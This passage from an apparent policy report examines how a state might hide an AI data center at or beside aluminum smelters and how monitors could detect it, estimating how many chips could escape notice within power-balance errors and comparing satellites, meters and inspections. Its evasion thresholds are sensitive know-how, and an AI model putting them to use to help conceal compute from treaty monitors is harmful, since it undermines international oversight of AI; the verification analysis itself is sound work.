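More conversions are likely. In 2025 Alcoa's finance chief, Molly Beerman, said the company was considering the sale of about 20 former sites and was prioritizing ten. Aluminium International Today's *Former Alcoa sites to become data centres* (2025) quotes her as saying that most still had electrical equipment useful to a data center, and that working with data center developers brought better prices than simply selling the assets. Alcoa hopes to raise $500 million to $1 billion. Bell adds in *From smelters to servers* that the company expects this to take five years and may keep a share in some sites through joint ventures.

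Alcoa's plan attracted wider attention on February 24, 2026, three weeks after the Hawesville sale. Reuters' *Alcoa seeks to sell 10 sites to data centres* (2026) reported that the ten sites were closed or curtailed and that Alcoa meant to complete the first sale by the end of June. Ritenbaugh's *Alcoa courts data center industry* covers the same remarks by Alcoa's chief executive, Bill Oplinger, and notes the irony that data centers are among the aluminum industry's biggest rivals for electricity.

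Alcoa's first prospective buyer was NYDIG, another Bitcoin company. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reported that the two were in advanced talks over Massena East and that Oplinger expected a deal around the middle of the year. Alcoa had evidently not completed its first sale by April. Hawesville therefore remains the firm example of a recent smelter sale for AI, and Massena East should count as a planned sale until Alcoa or the buyer confirms that it has closed.

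Monitors could easily leave closed smelters off their list of sites to inspect. Scher and colleagues propose inspecting all aluminum smelters, but analysts who track metal output have little reason to watch plants that make none. Yet a closed or curtailed smelter may still have a live substation, transmission lines for hundreds of megawatts and an owner looking for a new use. An idle smelter should be simple to check because it should draw very little power. If its load climbs back to several hundred megawatts and no alumina arrives, something other than smelting is using the power. Curtailed smelters are harder to judge because their owners can truthfully say that the plant may restart.

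### What a conversion keeps

| Site | Smelting stopped | What the new user kept | What changed | Computers running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 2022 | five circuits, substation, land | demolition, three new buildings, new cooling | planned from late 2027 |
| Beauharnois, Quebec | 2009 | at least one building, beside a hydroelectric dam | obsolete structures demolished, server towers and containers added | January 2013 |
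| Massena East, New York | 2014 | part of the old plant and its power connection | Bitcoin machines installed | 2018 |
| Rockdale, Texas | 2008 | land and access to transmission lines | new mining halls | about ten years after closure |
| Frederick, Maryland | 2005 | mainly the land | smelter demolished, new buildings and power supply | campus developed from 2021 |

The power connection is the most valuable part of a smelter site for a new user. As Hawesville shows most clearly, it transfers well if the new user arrives before the equipment decays or the utility gives the capacity to somebody else. Closed power stations can also have large, ready connections, and a monitor's list of such places should include them. TeraWulf's earlier campus, Lake Mariner in New York, is on the site of a former 685 MW coal plant.

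Almost everything specific to smelting is useless to the new owner, so developers remove it or leave it to rust. Conversion therefore destroys much of the equipment that would support a false declaration, unless the owner keeps it for appearance. None of these companies had any reason to do that.

These projects don't show whether someone could convert a site in secret, or how easily. Their owners announced them, often before work began, because they wanted customers, investors and permits. A successful secret conversion would not appear in the public record, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exists.

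The schedules are somewhat more informative. TeraWulf expects about two years from purchase to full operation, and OVH needed one year to open a much smaller site. A satellite that got one clear image a month would have twelve to twenty-four chances to detect the work. There would be fewer chances if a state built faster, and xAI needed only about four months to install its first 100,000 chips in the Memphis factory.

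Hawesville could also provide the missing test of whether analysts or software can tell a smelter from a data center. Archived images show the smelter working and then idle. New images of the same site will show demolition, construction and eventually a working data center of known power, and public records can be used to date each stage. Analysts could look at the images without the dates to see how soon they recognize the change.

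## How much compute could go unnoticed beside a working plant

When a working smelter shares its power connection with an undeclared data center, its metal, deliveries and emissions are all genuine. Apart from the data center itself, only the amount of electricity is out of place, so the monitor has to do a subtraction:

unexplained power = power the site draws − metal produced × specific energy consumption

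The result of this calculation is almost never exactly zero, even at a plant with no hidden data center, because every term has an error. The calculation therefore cannot reveal a data center that uses less power than the combined error.

### From an error to a number of chips

If a monitor can predict the power use of a 500 MW smelter to within 3 percent, up to 15 MW could go to something else without contradicting the prediction. An H100 needs about 1.3 kW, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 15 MW would run about 11,500 of them. Recent hardware needs less, about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent.

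| Error in the expected power | Unexplained power | H100s at 1.3 kW | Recent H100-equivalents at 1.1 kW | Time for the recent chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 MW | 3,800 | 4,500 | 2.6 days |
| 3% | 15 MW | 11,500 | 13,600 | 21 hours |
| 10% | 50 MW | 38,500 | 45,500 | 6 hours |

The times follow the method of Scher and colleagues, who assume every chip computes at its full rated speed. Real training runs usually reach a third to a half of that speed, so they would take two to three times as long. Even at those speeds, a cluster within the 3 percent error would exceed the draft agreement's ceiling in less than three days.

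More efficient AI chips will make the same error more serious, because each unexplained megawatt will power more compute. Scher and colleagues would ban research into such chips partly for this reason.

A data center of several hundred megawatts is far too big to hide within such errors. Suppose the site draws 500 MW and its cells use 14 MWh per tonne of aluminum. If 100 MW went to computers, the smelter would make 250,000 tonnes a year, and the site would appear to use 17.5 MWh per tonne. That figure would rise to 23.3 with 200 MW going to computers, and to 35 with 300 MW. Published figures for working smelters range from about 13 to 17, so the owner of the 300 MW data center would have to claim that the smelter used about twice as much electricity per tonne as the least efficient of them.

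A monitor that knew a site's power use and tonnage but nothing about its cells could miss a large data center because of this same range. A site that appeared to use 17 MWh per tonne might be an old smelter, or it might be an excellent one that used 13 MWh per tonne and had 118 MW left over. That is enough to run about 107,000 recent H100-equivalents, a cluster as powerful as the world's largest in September 2024.

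Power use at hydrogen plants and steelworks also varies for legitimate reasons. Worn stacks can raise an electrolysis plant's consumption by 10 percent, which is 50 MW at a 500 MW plant. An arc furnace's consumption per tonne depends on scrap quality and the length of pauses, and could easily vary by 20 percent. But an ordinary steelworks with an arc furnace averages only about 100 MW, so a 20 percent variation would leave 20 MW unexplained, enough for about 18,000 H100-equivalents.

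### Why the expected figure is the weak point

The metal produced and the power used are the easier things to measure. Electricity meters for connections this large are usually accurate to about 0.2 percent, and the instruments that step down the current and voltage to levels the meters can handle add a similar error. Good truck and rail scales are accurate to a few tenths of a percent. Together, these errors amount to perhaps half a percent of the site's power, or 2.5 MW.

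Metal still in the cells adds an error that the monitor can reduce by measuring over a longer period. A large cell holds roughly 20 tonnes of liquid aluminum, so 285 cells hold about 5,700 tonnes. If that stock changed by a tenth, the difference would be about 2 percent of a month's output but only 0.2 percent of a year's.

Specific energy consumption is much harder to determine. A monitor who applied the 2015 European average to a plant that performed like the Chinese average would overlook about 40 MW. Averages also hide differences between plants, and the International Aluminium Institute publishes both its energy and output data only by region.

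Detailed research on individual plants helps, but it has gaps too. Moya, Boulamati and colleagues (2015), in *Energy Efficiency and GHG Emissions*, built a database of aluminum plants in the European Union and Iceland for the European Commission. They estimated the best efficiency each plant could attain and how far short it fell, which is close to what a monitor needs. But some of the data, notably on the plants' technical configuration, were not public, so they relied on estimates and some reverse engineering. A foreign monitor would probably have more trouble in a closed country than researchers working for the Commission had in Europe.

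A smelter's consumption also changes over time, because it depends on the cell voltage and on current efficiency, the share of the current that ends up producing metal:

MWh of direct current per tonne = 2.98 × cell voltage ÷ current efficiency

At 4.2 volts and 94 percent current efficiency, a potline uses 13.3 MWh per tonne of aluminum. If current efficiency fell to 92 percent, the same potline would make about 2 percent less metal from the same power, and the monitor would find about 10 MW unexplained. The monitor could then mistake a technical problem for a hidden data center with 9,000 H100-equivalents.

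Smelters that vary their power to help the grid are especially likely to cause this confusion. The model in *Thermal-Mass Coupled Modeling and Optimal Scheduling of Aluminum Smelting Loads* (2026) lets current efficiency vary with the state of the cell, because changes in power disturb the cell's temperature. *Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells* (2025) cites earlier findings that efficiency falls as the molten salt gets further above its freezing point. The size of this effect depends on the cell technology, and nobody had yet measured it for the cells in that study, so its calculations leave it out. A monitor therefore could not rely on a standard correction.

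An analyst with the plant's design data and several years of its records could therefore probably estimate its power use to within 3 percent. With public figures alone, an error of 10 percent is more realistic, and the figures for Hawesville disagreed by about 12 percent. These percentages are judgments, because nobody has published a trial in which analysts predicted the power use of several smelters and then checked the meters.

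### How nuclear inspectors treat a discrepancy

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with uranium and plutonium. They add what arrived to a plant's opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with the next stocktaking. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero, because nobody can measure the contents of every pipe and filter exactly. So the inspectors test whether it is larger than measurement error would normally produce.

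That test requires knowing the normal error well. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) draws on more than 30 years of the agency's own measurements, each paired with the value the state had declared. It estimates random errors, which tend to cancel out over many measurements, separately from systematic errors, which don't. A wrong assumption about a smelter's energy use per tonne of aluminum is a systematic error, so another year of meter readings would not correct it.

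A monitor applying the same test to smelters would miss some data centers above its alarm level and flag some plants that have none. Suppose the standard error of its prediction is 1.5 percent, or 7.5 MW, and it investigates any site with more than 15 MW unexplained. About one in 44 plants without a hidden data center would exceed that by chance. If all 249 smelters in the inventory mentioned earlier were this size, each check would produce about six false alarms. A 15 MW data center would trigger an investigation only half the time, because the error is as likely to reduce the discrepancy as to increase it. The monitor would have at least a 95 percent chance of noticing a data center only if it drew about 27 MW or more, enough for 25,000 H100-equivalents. Raising the alarm level to 22.5 MW would remove nearly all the false alarms, but the monitor would then have that chance only at about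 35 MW or more.

Inspectors at large nuclear plants have learned not to rely on this arithmetic alone. A big reprocessing plant may handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year with an expected error of about 1 percent, or 80 kg, which is ten times what the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and checks of the building. A monitor at a smelter would need to do the same, because 3 percent of a smelter's power is far more than a prohibited training run needs. The monitor would also have less time. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, whereas a cluster within the 3 percent error would need only days to complete such a run.

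At 14 MWh per tonne, China's smelters draw about 73 GW, and 3 percent of that would run about two million H100-equivalents. Monitors could detect a surplus spread across many plants by adding up the discrepancies, because random errors fall in both directions and partly cancel. If 100 plants of equal size each had an independent error of 1.5 percent, the error in their total would be 0.15 percent, and a surplus of 3 percent at all of them would be unmistakable. This would not help if the monitor had used the same mistaken assumption for every plant.

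### Meters, current records and drawings

The monitor can avoid much of the uncertainty by measuring where the electricity goes. Meters on the lines into the rectifiers, and on their direct-current output, show how much power reaches the potline, so the efficiency of the cells matters much less. The monitor can then concentrate on the other feeders, which at this plant might carry 20 MW for fans, compressors, the casthouse and the anode plant. An extra 15 MW would raise that to 35 MW. If the monitor knew the legitimate load on those feeders to within 20 percent, only about 4 MW could go unnoticed, enough for about 3,600 H100-equivalents.

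Records of cell current and voltage provide a further check. The amount of metal depends on the current, the number of cells and the current efficiency, so the monitor can calculate output without relying on the casthouse's sales figures. If the cells had become less efficient, the records would be consistent with a lower tonnage and would show that the potline had used the missing power. The records would have to cover the same hours as the meters, and someone other than the operator would need to test the instruments.

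If the smelter has its own power station, the monitor needs meters on the generators too. Leaving sealed equipment at a plant between visits has ample precedent. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals.

Inspectors would also compare the buildings with their drawings. The IAEA calls this design information verification and, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, does part of it while a plant is under construction. At a smelter, inspectors would also follow the electrical diagram and ask what each large cable and cooling pipe serves. Walking around the potrooms would not be enough, because a 15 MW data center might need only 3,000 square meters, a small part of a site with two halls 900 meters long. An old plant's drawings may be wrong or missing, in which case inspectors would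 have to survey the site themselves.

If a host refused entry, inspectors could still work at the gate. Under the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories but could not enter the factories. A similar arrangement at a smelter could confirm how much alumina arrived and how much metal left, but it would not show which feeder the electricity went through.

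### What inspectors could demand

Any party to the draft agreement could request a challenge inspection if it had credible information about dangerous AI activities. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. In the meantime, other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These measures matter at a shared site because 15 MW of recent servers would fill only about 90 racks, weighing about 125 tonnes in total.

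The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it could approve an inspection only by consensus. Each country could therefore block an inspection of its own smelters, which would give the strongest protection to the two states most able to build a large hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

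They would also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. If a country had 100 smelters and inspectors had no other right of entry, visiting each one once would take five years. The limit is hard to reconcile with their suggestion of sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters. A separate right to routine visits would solve the problem and leave the 20 challenge inspections for sites with a real discrepancy.

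Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful to foreign monitors for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. That may be right for a data center with its own grid connection, but beside a 500 MW smelter, 10,000 H100-equivalents would add only about 2 percent to the load. They also rate inspections as very useful for clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents. That rating is more convincing for a shared site, because an inspector could easily tell servers from smelting cells.

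Baker and colleagues put less weight on inspections. They list inspections of suspect sites, design checks and satellite images among 15 supplementary methods that they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent. A footnote acknowledges that a state might hide a data center in what looks like another kind of facility, but they expect this to cost more and involve more accomplices than building one openly. Hiding a data center beside a working smelter probably takes fewer accomplices than replacing the smelter with one, since the smelter's crews keep their jobs and may never enter the other building.

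A host would have some legitimate reasons to limit access. Smelter operators protect their cell designs, control settings, customers and electricity prices. Inspectors need none of these to see whether a room contains computers, and the host could cover a control screen without closing the room. The harder conflict is over the power and tonnage readings, which together show how much electricity the plant uses per tonne. Competitors could use that figure to estimate its costs. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data generally less sensitive than other intelligence, but that is more plausible for a site's total load than for every feeder inside it. An inspection agency could keep the detailed readings confidential and report only whether the plant's power use was accounted for.

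The host could also object on grounds of sovereignty or military secrecy. Under the draft, both the host and the party requesting the inspection must approve the inspectors, so a host could delay by rejecting names unless the two sides had agreed on a list beforehand. The draft also doesn't specify how much of a site inspectors may enter. If they may enter the potrooms but not a locked building next to them, they can confirm that the smelter works but not what the building contains. Baker and colleagues note that when a party refuses to cooperate, other states could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or could make the refusal itself a breach. Such a rule would be reasonable when the host won't explain a large building's power supply.

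### Satellites, records and visits compared

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready. The table applies that idea to a 500 MW smelter site. Every entry is a judgment, because nobody has tested any of these levels of access against a disguised data center.

| Access | Imitation | Replacement | Sharing | Honest plants likely to raise an alarm |
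|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | probably exposed within a year or so | probably exposed, if analysts have earlier images | probably missed at tens of megawatts, probably noticed at several hundred | idle or starting smelters, cloudy sites, plants with unusual cooling |
| Satellites with utility and customs data | very probably exposed | very probably exposed | probably exposed above about 50 MW, or 25–30 MW with good plant data | old or inefficient plants, plants that vary their load, sites with other tenants |
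| Inspection of every building, with meters | almost certainly exposed | almost certainly exposed | almost certainly exposed, even at a few megawatts | few, mainly openly run computers that the owner never declared |

A monitor with only satellite images can't measure electricity use, so it relies heavily on spotting cooling equipment. Because a working smelter needs some cooling of its own, Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of roughly 10 MW for undisguised data centers is too optimistic for one beside a smelter. Imitation and replacement are easier to notice because they would require hundreds of megawatts of cooling next to cold potrooms. There could be many false alarms, though, because smelters stop and restart for ordinary commercial reasons.

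The power balance depends on accurate utility and customs data. The utility in a closed country may belong to the same government as the data center. Customs data from exporting countries are more independent, but they seldom show how much alumina reached one smelter. The table's figures for sharing therefore hold only if the monitor has reliable tonnage for the individual site. Without it, even a discrepancy of 100 MW could come from an error in the metal figures.

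Sites with several tenants would cause a different kind of false alarm. At Mo i Rana, for example, the Bitcoin data center's expected 40 MW would have looked unexplained until the monitor saw the tenants' separate bills.

An inspection would leave uncertainty mostly about places the inspectors did not enter. Ordinary control computers would raise little concern because they are far below the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A large cryptocurrency mine might take longer to distinguish from an AI data center because it also has racks and cooling, but inspectors could identify the chips.
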